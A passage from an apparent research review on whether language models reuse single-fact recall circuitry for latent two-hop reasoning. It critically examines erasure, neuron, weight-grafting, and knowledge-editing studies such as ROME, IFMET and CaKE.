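On two-hop prompts, erasing the bridge entity at layers 17 to 19 lowered the probability of the answer. Erasing a random unrelated token made no significant difference at any layer. On direct questions, erasing the subject also had no significant effect, except at the input layer.

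This is good evidence that GPT-J works through the bridge entity and that at least part of the second hop happens at the final position. It is much weaker evidence about which components carry out that hop. In a direct question, the subject's name never builds up at the final position, so there is little there to erase. The erasure could therefore affect only the two-hop query even if the same head serves both. For example, a head in layer 20 might read the wife's name from the token "Lennon" in the direct question and from "Imagine" in the two-hop query, where it uses the trace of Lennon at the final position to select the token it reads from.

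### Can an MLP's output show what the MLP retrieved?

Zhang and colleagues then asked which component gets from the bridge entity to the answer. They tested the MLP layers, since earlier work had tied factual recall to them. This time they applied the erasure to *m*ₗ, the output of the MLP layer at the final position, and measured

$$IE_m = p_l(e_3 \mid m_l) - p_l(e_3 \mid m_l^{*})$$

where the logit lens reads both probabilities from the MLP output itself. The effect was positive in layers 17 to 21. They concluded that a second hop retrieves its fact from deep MLP layers, whereas a direct question relies on shallow ones.

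The formula does not support that conclusion. An MLP layer computes an output vector from an input vector, so changing the output can't alter what the layer retrieved from the input. If we erase "Spain" from the output and then read "Madrid" from the same output, no lookup happens in between, and the loss can only come from the arithmetic of the erasure.

For example, suppose the output vectors for "Spain" and "Madrid" each have length 1 and their dot product is 0.3. Moving the MLP output directly against "Spain" until its score falls by 10 also lowers the score of "Madrid" by 3. The least-squares step is meant to hold the other scores steady, but it generally can't hold them all because a vocabulary has many more tokens than a vector has dimensions. Erasing an unrelated control token would lower the score of "Madrid" only a little, because their output vectors overlap less. The experiment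 could therefore produce a clear effect for the bridge entity and none for the control even if the MLP layer had looked up nothing.

An appendix to the paper describes a correction that adds back enough of the answer's vector to keep the answer's probability unchanged at the point of the intervention. This makes sense for the first experiment, because any drop in that probability at the last layer must then come from later computation. In the MLP experiment, the correction would keep the measured effect near zero regardless of what the layer did.

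A better test would change what the layer reads. In GPT-J, the MLP layer takes its input from the vector that the previous layer produced, so the quantity to measure is

$$p_l\big(e_3 \mid \mathrm{MLP}_l(h_{l-1})\big) - p_l\big(e_3 \mid \mathrm{MLP}_l(h_{l-1}^{*})\big)$$

Zhang and colleagues may have run something closer to this than their formula suggests, since the caption of their control on direct questions refers to the MLP's input, although the main text defines the intervention on the output. The claim about deep MLP layers may still be right, because something above layer 17 uses the bridge entity, and MLP layers at the final position are natural candidates. Zhang and colleagues also built an editing method on this claim, which provides a different kind of evidence. Their contrasting claim, that direct questions rely on shallow MLP layers, comes from earlier studies such as that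 of Meng and colleagues.

### Which layers promote the answer?

Biran and colleagues instead applied the logit lens to what each attention layer and each MLP layer added at the final position, and checked whether the top token was the one the model went on to generate. For each layer type, the table gives the share of queries in which at least one layer produced a match, and the average layer where the first match occurred.

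| Model | Attention, correct answers | MLP, correct answers | Attention, wrong answers | MLP, wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 2 7B | 25.5%, layer 24.7 | 33.2%, layer 25.2 | 14.8%, layer 23.4 | 28.4%, layer 26.0 |
| LLaMA 2 13B | 28.8%, layer 32.0 | 68.5%, layer 33.1 | 14.2%, layer 27.0 | 51.5%, layer 31.7 |
| LLaMA 3 8B | 9.7%, layer 26.7 | 17.6%, layer 27.8 | 25.3%, layer 27.4 | 11.8%, layer 24.6 |
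| LLaMA 3 70B | 21.9%, layer 56.3 | 48.1%, layer 68.0 | 21.8%, layer 65.7 | 36.1%, layer 67.0 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 11.5%, layer 21.8 | 36.4%, layer 20.5 | 28.2%, layer 23.4 | 33.6%, layer 21.2 |
| Pythia 12B | 27.9%, layer 22.2 | 38.9%, layer 22.4 | 43.2%, layer 23.6 | 47.0%, layer 23.3 |

MLP layers promoted the prediction more often than attention did in every case except LLaMA 3 8B's wrong answers. Geva and colleagues had found the reverse for direct questions in GPT-2. Together, these results suggest but do not establish that attention heads answer direct questions and MLP layers answer second hops.

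But the two studies used different models, and Biran and colleagues did not report the same projections for direct questions. If MLP layers in LLaMA 2 13B also promote the answer to direct questions such as "The spouse of John Lennon is" in two thirds of cases, the contrast with GPT-2 comes from the difference in models and is not evidence about second hops. Checking this would take little extra work, because the researchers already had the direct questions and the code for the projections.

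MLP promotions may also be a poor guide to where the second lookup happens. When LLaMA 2 7B answered correctly, Patchscopes could recover the answer at the final position about nine layers before the average MLP promotion. In LLaMA 3 70B, the gap was about 37 layers. Many of these late MLP updates may be strengthening an answer that other components had already retrieved. Yao and colleagues describe this pattern for direct questions in GPT-2 Medium, where the answer is usually present by the middle to late layers and later layers raise its probability. For example, when the model completes "The official language of France is", "French" emerges after MLP layer 17.

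When LLaMA 3 8B answered correctly, an attention layer made the answer the top prediction in fewer than one query in ten, and an MLP layer did so in fewer than one in five. Most answers must therefore come from several partial contributions, as Chughtai and colleagues found for direct questions. A test that counts only the layers that make the answer the top prediction will miss most of the components involved, for both direct and two-hop questions.

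### Neurons and features

*Unveiling Factual Recall Behaviors of Large Language Models through Knowledge Neurons* (2024) does compare the same fact in both settings, and at a finer scale than whole layers. A neuron is a single unit inside an MLP layer. Its activation sets how much of a fixed vector it adds to the layer's output. The study defines a fact's knowledge neurons as the ones that contribute most to the correct answer. It estimates the contributions with integrated gradients, a method that scales a neuron's activation up from zero and adds up how sensitive the answer is to it along the way. The researchers located these neurons with several rewordings of the direct question, then measured their average activation,

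$$\mathrm{score}(\omega) = \frac{1}{|\omega|}\sum_{i \in \omega} a_i$$

where ω is the set of knowledge neurons for one fact and *a*ᵢ is the activation of neuron *i*.

The dataset has 4,550 two-hop questions about popular entities, and the researchers kept only those where the model knew both facts. In direct questions, the second fact's neurons scored 2.61 in Mistral 7B, 1.89 in LLaMA 2 7B and 1.72 in LLaMA 3 8B. In two-hop questions, these scores were lower by 11.8%, 8.2% and 9.0% respectively. Scores for the first fact's neurons fell by similar amounts, between 10.8% and 13.2%.

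We can't tell whether these falls are as small as they look without knowing how active the same neurons are on an unrelated question. If an unrelated question also gave 90% of the direct score, the neurons would not be responding to the fact in the two-hop case. The researchers also assume that a fact depends on the same neurons in every context, so they interpret a lower score as weaker recall. But the score would also fall if the network held a second copy of the fact in other neurons. To test the assumption, they would have to locate neurons again using the two-hop question and count how many appear in both sets.

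Setting the second fact's neurons to zero made 46.7% of correct two-hop answers wrong in Mistral 7B, 50.8% in LLaMA 2 7B and 53.0% in LLaMA 3 8B. Zeroing random neurons did so in 9.0%, 25.5% and 3.7% of cases, even though the random set was as large as the sets for both facts combined. Amplifying the second fact's neurons corrected 28.6% to 34.5% of wrong answers, compared with 0.9% to 17.8% for random neurons. The two-hop answer therefore depends on some of the neurons used to answer the direct question. This would not be expected if two-hop recall used a wholly separate copy of the fact, with its own neurons throughout.

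It is less clear what these neurons do. A late-layer neuron that only makes "Yoko Ono" more likely would count as a knowledge neuron for the Lennon marriage. Zeroing it would damage any question with that answer, including a two-hop question whose second hop retrieved her name from a different store. One way to check would be to zero the neurons located with "The spouse of John Lennon is" and then ask for the mother of Sean Lennon, who is also Yoko Ono. If that answer failed as often as the two-hop answer, the shared part would be the output of her name, and it would still be unclear whether the second hop reuses the link from Lennon to her. It would also help to know how often the same zeroing breaks the direct question. Losing half of the two-hop answers would mean the second hop depends fully on these neurons if half of the direct answers also failed, but only partly if all of them did.

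Another result from the study makes me more suspicious that the neurons track the answer or the relation. One or both facts fell below the study's threshold for recall in 44.3% of Mistral 7B's correct two-hop answers, 39.5% of LLaMA 2 7B's and 28.1% of LLaMA 3 8B's. In most of these cases, the second fact's neurons were active and the first fact's were not. The study treats this as a shortcut in which the model uses the second fact directly. But a model can't look up Lennon's wife as such before it has identified Lennon. It may have found him through other neurons, or the words "the spouse of" may be enough to activate some of the neurons attributed to the marriage.

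*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey et al., 2025), from Anthropic, traces how Claude 3.5 Haiku completes a prompt about the capital of the state containing Dallas. The researchers drew an attribution graph, which maps how features, or patterns of activity that researchers can label with a concept, feed into one another on a given prompt. In this graph, one path ran from Dallas features through Texas features to features that promote "Austin", and a more direct path ran from Dallas to Austin. When the researchers replaced the Texas features with California features, the model answered "Sacramento".

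The swap shows that Claude 3.5 Haiku uses the bridge entity on this prompt, but the result would be the same if the model used a second copy of the fact for two-hop recall. An attribution graph covers only one prompt, so the Dallas graph can't show whether a direct question about the capital of Texas uses the same features. Testing that would require a graph for the direct question and a comparison of the features that link Texas to Austin in each. Those linking features matter most because features for Texas and for saying "Austin" would probably appear in both graphs even if the lookups were separate.

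### Late recall when the subject is named

Several of these arguments treat a deep lookup as a sign that the second hop works differently. That would follow only if direct questions had no deep lookup of their own. Yu, Belinkov and Ananiadou (2025), in *Back Attention*, found something that looks like one. They studied 889 cases in which LLaMA 2 7B answered the two-hop query and both of its facts correctly, using the possessive form, as in "Mozart's mother is". Their method, logit flow, scores a neuron in the deeper layers by how much it raises the log probability of the answer *s*:

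$$\mathrm{Imp}(v) = \log p(s \mid h + v) - \log p(s \mid h)$$

Here *v* is what the neuron adds and *h* is the vector the layer receives. Neurons in lower MLP layers rarely affect the answer directly, so the method scores them by how strongly they activate the 300 most important neurons in the attention heads.

For direct questions, Yu and colleagues identified four stages:

1. At the subject, MLP neurons enrich the representation of Mozart.
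2. Attention neurons then extract his attributes there.
3. At the relation and the final position, MLP neurons carry out a further round of enrichment.
4. Attention and MLP neurons at those positions extract the specific answer.

The later stages are necessary because the relation comes after the entity. The vector at "Mozart's" is the same whether the next word is "mother" or "father", so it can make both Maria and Leopold available but can't favour the one being asked for. According to Yu and colleagues, layers 7 to 20 hold what the model knows about an entity in general, and layers 20 to 31 combine those features with the relation to produce an answer. They found the same four stages when they asked the model for the second-hop facts directly.

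When a query names Maria directly, the upper layers carry out a kind of lookup, using her features and the relation "spouse" to produce "Leopold". In the two-hop query "Mozart's mother's spouse is", the model identifies the mother before reaching those layers, and Yu and colleagues think it does use them for the second hop. They trace many failures to a representation of Maria that arrives too late to be processed properly. In 568 cases where all three entities were people, the correct answer ranked highest in 52.3%, the bridge entity (Maria in this example) in 42.4%, and the answer to "Mozart's spouse" in 5.3%. In the failures, the final position draws on the vector at "mother" around layer 28, which leaves only layers 28 to 31 to turn Maria into Leopold. These layers raise Leopold's probability, but they raise Maria's more.

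This account implies that a second hop uses the same late parameters as a direct question and skips most of the computation in the layers below. The evidence for shared parameters is weaker than the evidence for timing. Logit flow scores individual neurons, but the published averages sum those scores by layer and position, so two different sets of neurons in layers 20 to 31 could produce the same averages. Yu and colleagues also report that attention neurons at the relation positions matter much less than in direct questions, even in correct two-hop queries.

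In the possessive form, such as "Mozart's mother's spouse is", the word "spouse" comes after the description of the bridge entity, so the second lookup can't take place at the end of that description. It could in "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is", where "spouse" comes first. Results from the possessive form therefore probably overstate how much of the second hop takes place at the end of the prompt in the "spouse of" form.

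Nief, Reber and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Weight Grafting*, give stronger evidence that a late lookup is part of ordinary recall. They fine-tuned four models (a Llama 3 model, Gemma 1.1, GPT-2 XL and Pythia 2.8B) on synthetic facts about which actors appeared together in which films. This gave them two versions of each model, one that knew the new facts and one that didn't. They then ran the old version on a prompt and swapped in weights from the new version at chosen token positions. For component *c* at token *t*, the weights are

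$$\theta_c(t) = \begin{cases}\theta_c^{\mathrm{pre}} & \text{if } \gamma_c(t)=0\\ \theta_c^{\mathrm{ft}} & \text{if } \gamma_c(t)=1\end{cases}$$

where "pre" marks the old weights, "ft" marks the fine-tuned ones and γ is the researchers' choice. Only the fine-tuned weights contain the new facts, so the experiment reveals where the model needs them. Patching can't separate the parts so cleanly, because replacing a vector also removes whatever earlier layers had put into it.

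Swapping in the fine-tuned weights at both the first actor's name and the final position nearly restored the accuracy of the fully fine-tuned model. Swapping them in everywhere else left accuracy close to zero. Nief and colleagues counted an answer as correct if it was among the model's five most likely next tokens. In some cases, either position alone was enough. When only the name had the new weights, the model could add the new fact to its representation of the actor there, then extract it using the old weights. When only the final position had them, the model could recall the fact there from a representation of the actor that did not contain it.

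The second route is the kind of lookup that a second hop needs, but here the prompt names the subject. Nief and colleagues also examined which weights this route uses by comparing a model trained on the relevant facts with one that had learned only the form of the task. To get the second model, they used the reversal curse, the finding that models trained on "A starred with B" do not learn to answer the question from B's side. In Gemma and Llama 3, most of the recall at the final position came from the MLP layers in the last quarter of the network and the matrix that turns the heads' results into the attention layer's output. Recall also needed attention that had learned the task, both at the actor's name and at the final position.

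Zhang and colleagues treated retrieval from deep MLP layers at the final position as specific to second hops. Going by these results, direct questions can use it too, at least for recently learned facts. In LLaMA and Gemma models, the second hop may therefore reuse the ordinary recall route at the end of the prompt. The timing fits, since the last quarter of the network comes well after the layers where the bridge entity usually appears.

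The evidence from Nief and colleagues has several limits. They tested facts that the models learned through fine-tuning, and facts from pretraining may be stored differently. When they fine-tuned Gemma on 20 Wikipedia articles about recent films, both routes still worked but were weaker. A hybrid of two models shows that a route is enough to produce the answer, but not that the complete fine-tuned model relies on it. The actor's name also passed through every layer of the old model before the final position read it, whereas a bridge entity inferred from a song does not, so the late MLP layers may not recognise it as easily.

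The route at the final position was also much weaker in GPT-2 XL and Pythia than in Gemma and Llama 3. Nief and colleagues suggest that newer models have more expressive attention, though the four models differ in many other ways. The four did not include GPT-J, which Zhang and colleagues used, but GPT-J shares Pythia's parallel arrangement of attention and MLP layers. If its final-position route is also weak, GPT-J would answer direct questions mainly through enrichment at the subject, and the contrast with second hops would be sharper than in newer models.

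### Enrichment layers and extraction heads

*Opening the Black Box* (Pan, Liang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on multi-step reasoning, cites work by Biran and colleagues and by Yu and colleagues as evidence that layers specialise by depth. Specialisation has different consequences for the two main parts of single-fact recall.

Timing is the main obstacle to reusing the MLP layers that enrich a named subject for the second lookup. Hochman and colleagues found that a subject's attribute was ready by about layer 5 in LLaMA 3.1 8B, while Biran and colleagues first detected the bridge entity at around layer 9 in LLaMA 3 8B. If these averages hold for the same facts, the usual enrichment layers have already run before the bridge entity appears. In LLaMA 2 7B, the bridge entity also appears at around layer 9, but Yu and colleagues place general knowledge about entities in layers 7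 to 20, so part of the enrichment could still happen at the end of the description.

The lowest enrichment layers seem able to process an inferred entity if they receive it in time. In *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them*, inserting the bridge entity early enough recovered most of the second hop, although the inserted vector came from a sentence that named the entity. I think second hops make little use of these layers without such an intervention, even though the facts stored there would be usable.

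Timing is much less of a problem for extraction heads, and I think second hops likely reuse some of them, but the evidence is indirect. The knowledge-neuron study intervened only on MLP neurons, Zhang and colleagues' component test was also about MLP layers, and Nief and colleagues tested only single facts. Biran and colleagues' projections cover attention, but they don't include a direct question for comparison.

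A fairly simple experiment could test whether the two lookups share attention heads. Yao and colleagues identified mover heads, which attend from the final token to the subject and carry information from it. Researchers could find the mover heads for "The spouse of John Lennon is", disable them, and ask the two-hop query. They would also need to ask "The performer of Imagine is" to check that the first hop still works, and disable the same number of other heads in the same layers to measure the damage from any intervention of this size. If the two-hop answer failed about as often as the direct one while the first hop still worked, the heads would be shared. Zhang, Biran, Yu, Nief and their colleagues did not run this test.

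Relation heads would be a poor choice for this test because both prompts contain "the spouse of", which would activate them. Mover heads are a better choice because in the two-hop query they have to read from a token that doesn't name Lennon.

Weight grafting could test the late MLP layers in a similar way. Nief and colleagues leave multi-hop questions to future work, but their method would need little change. Researchers could fine-tune a model on an invented spouse for Lennon, run the old model on the two-hop query, and swap in the new weights only at the final position. If the answer changed to the invented spouse, the second hop would also be using the route that recalls new facts about named subjects. If the answer changed only when they swapped the weights at "Imagine", the second lookup would be happening there. If the fully fine-tuned model still answered "Yoko Ono", the new fact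 would not be reaching the second hop, so swapping weights at any choice of positions could not reveal a shared route.

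## If a stored fact is edited, does the second hop see the edit?

Editing a model's weights tests reuse more directly than comparing activations. If the model recalls Lennon's wife from the same weights for the direct question and the second hop, editing those weights to name a different wife should change both answers. Most researchers who run this kind of test want to know whether edits are reliable. MQuAKE, the benchmark used in several of the studies above, was designed to test this by pairing edited facts with multi-hop questions that depend on them. The results are still relevant to reuse, but only if we know what an edit changes.

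### How an edit rewrites a fact

Locate-then-edit methods find the MLP layers that seem to hold a fact, then rewrite their weights. They treat an MLP layer as a key-value store that turns its input *h* into a key, *k* = *f*(*W*ᵢₙ*h*), and the key into an output, *v* = *W*ₒᵤₜ*k*. At the token "Spain", the key represents Spain and the output carries facts about it, such as its capital. To change the capital, the editor computes the key *k*\* from a prompt that names Spain, uses gradient descent to find an output *v*\* that makes the model produce the new answer, and changes *W*ₒᵤₜ so that *W*ₒᵤₜ*k*\* = *v*\*.

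Meng and colleagues introduced the best-known method, ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), alongside their causal tracing experiments. He, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *On the Limitations of Rank-One Model Editing in Answering Multi-hop Questions*, give its update as

$$\hat W = W + \frac{(v^{*}-Wk^{*})\,(C^{-1}k^{*})^{\top}}{(C^{-1}k^{*})^{\top}k^{*}}$$

where *W* is the old output matrix and *C* summarises the keys that the layer produces on a sample of ordinary text. Multiplying the new matrix by any other key *k* shows how much of the edit that key receives:

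$$\hat W k = Wk + \alpha(k)\,(v^{*}-Wk^{*}), \qquad \alpha(k)=\frac{k^{*\top}C^{-1}k}{k^{*\top}C^{-1}k^{*}}$$

For the key computed from "Spain", α is 1 and the layer outputs *v*\*. For a key with α near 0, the layer outputs about what it did before. The edit is selective by design, so that changing Spain's capital leaves France's alone. But this also means that a second hop can receive the edit only if its key at the edited layer is similar to the one for the word "Spain".

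MEMIT, ROME's successor, spreads an edit over several layers and can write thousands of facts at once. PMET refines the method for finding the new output. Both still compute their keys from prompts that name the subject, and both edit early layers.

### Moving Spain's capital to Hartford

Zhang and colleagues illustrate the problem with an edit that changes the capital of Spain from Madrid to Hartford. The edited fact is the first hop in "The mayor of the capital city of Spain is", which names Spain, and the second hop in "The capital city of the country where Barcelona is located is", where Spain is the bridge entity.

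After PMET edits to layers 3 to 8, GPT-J correctly answered 64.29% of two-hop questions from MQuAKE when the edited fact was the first hop and 2.93% when it was the second. Each case had its own set of about 300 questions. Before the edits, the model gave the original answers to 50.62% of the questions in the first-hop set and 41.72% in the second-hop set. With sentences to complete instead of questions, the edited model scored 43.37% for first-hop edits and 4.60% for second-hop edits.

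The second-hop failure is more striking because the edit makes the answer itself more likely, whereas after a first-hop edit the model still has to recall something about Hartford.

An accuracy of 2.93% doesn't show what the model answered instead, but Zhang and colleagues counted old and new answers on a larger set of 3,000 questions with two to four hops. In the 786 cases with edits towards the end of the chain, the model edited with PMET gave the new answer 6.52% of the time and the old answer 41.85% of the time. The edits had almost no effect on these questions, since the unedited model's figures were 7.00% and 44.27%. When the edits fell towards the start of the chain, old answers dropped from 38.43% in the unedited model to 23.60%.

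Two complications make it harder to blame the latent second hop alone. First, the model could also keep answering "Madrid" because it directly associates Barcelona and capitals with Madrid, which an edit to Spain would not change. Zhang and colleagues' erasure experiment suggests that GPT-J does use the bridge entity on such questions, though perhaps not on all of them. Second, written reasoning helped less than expected. With a prompt that asked for intermediate steps, PMET's rate of new answers in the 786 cases rose only to 11.91%, while the rate of old answers stayed at 43.22%. If GPT-J had written "Spain" and then used the edited fact, the problem should mostly have disappeared. Either it often did not follow its own steps, or the edit often failed in the longer text.

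### Editing the deeper layers as well

Zhang and colleagues concluded that the second hop reads an unedited copy of the fact in deeper MLP layers, and designed IFMET to change both copies. The first stage is an ordinary PMET edit. For the second stage, they collected Wikidata facts that lead to the edited subject, such as Barcelona being in Spain, and turned them into two-hop prompts. They then edited layers 16 to 20 at the last token of these prompts to make the model give the new answer, "Hartford".

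In the 786 cases, models edited with IFMET gave the new answer 33.38% of the time, up from 6.52% with PMET, and the old answer 24.25% of the time, down from 41.85%. The second-stage prompts use the same types of relation as the test questions, so some of the gain may come from similar wording.

Zhang and colleagues' ablations, which removed or altered one part of the method at a time, are more informative about reuse. The table shows results for GPT-J on a subset of MQuAKE. The direct and reworded columns give the share of cases in which the new answer was more probable than the old one, though the model might not have output it. The last column gives the share of neighbouring facts that the edit left unchanged.

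| Edit | Multi-hop accuracy | Direct prompt | Reworded prompt | Neighbouring facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PMET only | 15.94% | 88.21% | 85.59% | 78.60% |
| IFMET | 28.38% | 99.56% | 90.17% | 69.87% |
| PMET, then direct prompts in deep layers | 17.69% | 100.00% | 86.24% | 77.71% |
| PMET, then two-hop prompts in shallow layers | 15.07% | 99.56% | 86.90% | 70.31% |
| Two-hop prompts in deep layers only | 23.14% | 66.59% | 41.48% | 62.61% |

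Using two-hop prompts in shallow layers did not help, probably because the final position contains little trace of Spain that early. Moving the second stage to a different token also removed most of the gain, leaving accuracy at 18.12%.

The version that used direct prompts to edit deep layers is harder to reconcile with Zhang and colleagues' explanation. It changed the answer to the direct question in every case but raised multi-hop accuracy by less than two points. If those layers held a single copy of the fact that every late lookup used, the edit should have reached the second hop too. Whether an edit reached the second hop therefore depended on the prompt that supplied the key as well as on the layers edited.

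When Zhang and colleagues edited only the deep layers, using two-hop prompts, they obtained more than half of IFMET's gain. The new answer also became more probable than the old one on 66.59% of direct prompts, although the edit used no direct prompts. This suggests that the deep layers also contribute to answering direct questions, as expected from Nief and colleagues' late route.

The overlap is only partial, since the figure fell to 41.48% when the direct prompts were reworded. Some of the overlap could also come from an edit that promotes "Hartford" too widely, because 37% of neighbouring facts changed, compared with 21% under PMET. The same version gave similar results in LLaMA 2 7B, 56.55% on direct prompts and 39.08% on reworded ones.

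### Does depth decide whether the edit arrives?

The results so far leave two explanations. The deeper layers may hold a second copy of the fact that the edit did not change. Or the second hop may use the edited weights but never produce the key to which the editor attached the new fact.

He and colleagues used ROME to edit the second-hop facts of 359 two-hop questions in GPT-J, varying the depth of the edit. I calculated the ratio in the table from their figures, and the last column comes from a separate test on 100 facts.

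| Edited layers | Direct question, reworded | Two-hop question | Two-hop as a share of direct | Neighbouring facts intact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 79.7% | 3.9% | 5% | 76.3% |
| 10 | 72.1% | 6.7% | 9% | 69.3% |
| 15 | 52.6% | 8.9% | 17% | 65.6% |
| 20 | 28.1% | 10.0% | 36% | 65.6% |
| 5, 8, 11, 15, 17 and 20 | 91.6% | 39.8% | 43% | 17.0% |

Two-hop accuracy gets closer to direct accuracy as the edit moves to deeper layers. A second copy of the fact in the upper layers would produce this trend, but so would a bridge entity that forms too late to pass through an early edited layer. The model also answers the direct question less reliably after deeper edits, which He and colleagues traced partly to the keys. They compared the keys that GPT-J computes for the same subject in the edit prompt and in a reworded prompt. The average cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same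 way, fell from about 0.80 at layer 5 to about 0.50 at layer 25. Both prompts named the subject, so a representation of Spain that the model infers from Barcelona probably resembles the original key even less, although they did not measure this.

Editing six layers at once raised two-hop accuracy to 39.8%, but I don't think this shows that the second hop read six copies of the fact. The edited model preferred the new answer to the correct one for 83% of the neighbouring facts. If changing Spain's capital to Hartford also makes the model give Hartford as the capital for other subjects, it can answer the Barcelona question correctly without identifying Spain. He and colleagues also found that the original answer was still among the ten most likely tokens in 46% of cases after an edit. They suggest that ROME adds a stronger competing signal and leaves the old fact in place. In that case, any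 route that does not trigger the new signal will still lead to Madrid.

AlphaEdit, a 2025 method that also edits early MLP layers, is the opposite case. It restricts its changes to directions that barely affect other stored keys, and *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them* reports that it kept 93% to 99% of facts about other subjects of the same relation. After AlphaEdit edited the first hop, Qwen2.5 7B answered 58% of two-hop questions, Llama 3 8B answered 30% and Qwen3 8B answered 39%. After it edited only the second hop, they answered 9%, 6% and 12%.

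The same study found that ordinary fine-tuning on the edited statement and six paraphrases, with no two-hop examples, gave correct answers to 81% to 89% of the questions whose answer was the new object. But it preserved only 26% to 42% of the neighbouring facts, so much of this success could be spillover. Across these methods, edits tied closely to the named subject tend to miss the second hop, and edits that reach it tend to damage other facts too. A mismatch between the edited key and the key the second hop uses explains this pattern well.

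### Circuit-aware editing

Yao, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *CaKE*, make the same point about keys by describing a gate: an edited layer adds the new fact only when its input matches the representation of the edited subject. A ROME edit at layer 5 therefore has no effect if the bridge entity appears only above that layer. An edit near the top can instead miss the first hop, which may finish before reaching the edited layer.

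Results by position are consistent with this account. In LLaMA 3 8B Instruct, ROME answered 16.66% of questions with an edited first hop and 7.81% with an edited second hop. WISE, which adds new weights in later layers, scored 49.85% and 67.36%. In Qwen2.5 7B Instruct, ROME scored 10.57% and 8.33%, and WISE scored 8.33% and 33.59%. When the second hop is edited, the edited object is also the answer, so WISE's advantage there shows only that a late edit can reach the output.

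Yao and colleagues examined why unedited models fail at two-hop questions when they know both facts. Using Biran and colleagues' dataset, they patched in a different bridge entity at the final position. For a question about the currency of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands, replacing France with China should change the answer to the renminbi. The answer changed as expected in 85.35% of cases in LLaMA 3 and 97.29% in Qwen2.5. Replacing the second relation, so that the model should give France's capital instead, worked in 56.20% and 55.40% of cases.

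They then divided the questions into three groups. In the correct group, the model answered the two-hop question. In the inconsistent group, it failed, but it could use the same second fact after a different first hop. In the incorrect group, it failed with every first hop they tried. Patchscopes gave these detection rates at the final position:

| Model | Entity | Correct | Inconsistent | Incorrect |
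|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 3 8B Instruct | Bridge entity | 67.8% | 59.8% | 17.7% |
| LLaMA 3 8B Instruct | Answer | 56.5% | 22.7% | 18.3% |
| Qwen2.5 7B Instruct | Bridge entity | 52.9% | 63.7% | 18.9% |
| Qwen2.5 7B Instruct | Answer | 71.2% | 39.4% | 25.2% |

The inconsistent group best distinguishes the two explanations. In these cases, the model stores the second fact where a second hop can use it, and the bridge entity is about as detectable as in correct cases. The lookup's failure therefore can't be explained by a missing deep copy, but it could be explained by a bridge representation that is too weak or too different from the one the lookup responds to. Yao and colleagues favour a weak signal, partly because back-patching repaired these cases better than copying the bridge entity from the description to the final position. For the incorrect group, copying usually worked better,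 which suggests that the bridge entity had not reached the final position.

CaKE, short for circuit-aware knowledge editing, trains the model on prompts that use the new fact as either the first or second hop. Suppose the edit makes a person a citizen of Japan. One prompt assigns coloured clothes to several people and asks for the citizenship of whoever wears green, so the model must identify the person first and the citizenship is the second hop. Another says which page of a book mentions each country and asks for the page that mentions that person's country, so the citizenship is the first hop. The clothes and pages are arbitrary, to avoid leaking the answers to later tests. CaKE trains on these examples with LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that learns small additions to the existing weights, across all layers.

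On one version of MQuAKE, LLaMA 3 8B Instruct answered 57.1% of multi-hop questions correctly after editing with CaKE. The score was 36.5% with Yao and colleagues' reimplementation of IFMET, 24.6% with fine-tuning on the plain facts, 15.5% with ROME and 10.0% with MEMIT. After the ROME edits, the model answered 86.4% of the individual hops correctly, so its low multi-hop score was not due to a failure to learn the edits.

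*Write Facts the Way Models Read Them* retested CaKE and found more mixed results. In its Qwen2.5 test set, 241 of 300 two-hop questions ended in the newly written object, which favours methods that make that object more likely in general. On 213 questions where the edited fact was the first hop and the model had to supply the second from its own knowledge, CaKE scored 27% in Qwen2.5, 34% in Llama 3 and 31% in Qwen3, while plain fine-tuning scored 30% in all three. CaKE also preserved only 25% to 39% of neighbouring facts. Yao and colleagues had found little damage on general benchmarks such as MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, but these would not show whether editing one person's citizenship had changed other people's.

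### A second copy or the wrong key?

I think a mismatched key explains why edits miss the second hop better than a second copy of the fact does. It accounts for the failure of direct prompts in deep layers, which a second copy alone does not, and it follows from how ROME limits its changes. The late arrival of the bridge entity is probably one of the main causes of the mismatch.

But a mismatched key doesn't imply that the model stores the fact only once, because the unedited model still gets "Madrid" from somewhere. Suppose that, in the Barcelona question, an edited layer receives a key with α = 0.05 and that the old matrix already maps this key to an output containing "Madrid". The same matrix then serves both questions, but the model has learned to link two quite different keys to the same capital. An edit or further training would have to change each link separately, so for the purposes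 of reuse, the shared weights would hold two copies of the fact.

Researchers could measure how close a model comes to this case by computing α for the keys at "Barcelona", at the end of the description and at the final position. This would add little work because ROME already requires *C* and *k*\*. A causal test would repeat the insertion experiment from *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them* on a model with an edited second hop, inserting the representation of a named Spain below the edited layers. An answer of "Hartford" would show that the edited weights can perform the second hop when they receive the right input. To find out where the model gets "Madrid" without the insertion, researchers would then have to disable the deep MLP layers one group at a time and see which ones the old answer depends on.

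## Can a fact taught on its own serve as a second hop in a pretrained model?

An edit to the capital of Spain has to overcome the model's existing link to Madrid, but an invented fact has no existing link to overcome. Researchers can teach the model an invented fact through direct statements, check that the model recalls it, and then ask a question that needs the fact as the second hop. If the second hop uses the same components as single-fact recall, the model should answer correctly without further training.

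### Two invented facts

In *The Two-Hop Curse* (2024, later revised as *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*), Balesni, Korbak and Evans invented both facts in every question. Each of their 693 triplets links a person to a spouse and the spouse to a birth city. For example, the spouse of Russ is Hay, and the birth city of Hay is Showing. The pairings are arbitrary, so a model can't have learned the answers, or a shortcut to them, in pretraining. The training data gave each fact in 30 wordings and kept the two facts of a triplet in separate documents.

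For 450 triplets, Balesni and colleagues also included the two-hop question in the data, answered once with written reasoning and once without, to encourage the model to learn a general way of combining facts. For the other 243, they included only the single facts and kept the two-hop questions for the test.

They fine-tuned Llama 3 8B Instruct, Qwen2.5 7B Instruct, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini. All four learned the single facts and did well on the held-out two-hop questions when they could write out the intermediate step. Without written reasoning, their accuracy was at chance.

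A model can improve slowly before its accuracy rises, so for Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 the researchers also tracked the loss, which falls as the model gives the correct answer more probability. Throughout training, this loss stayed almost identical to the loss on answers shuffled between questions, so the models gave Hay's real birthplace about as much probability as someone else's. In Llama 3, removing the two-hop examples from the training data did not change this.

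The single-fact test reused questions from training, so a perfect score could reflect memorised wording. The models' success with written reasoning is better evidence that they had learned usable facts, because once "Hay" was in the text, they could go on to produce "Showing".

### Forcing the order and encouraging the first hop

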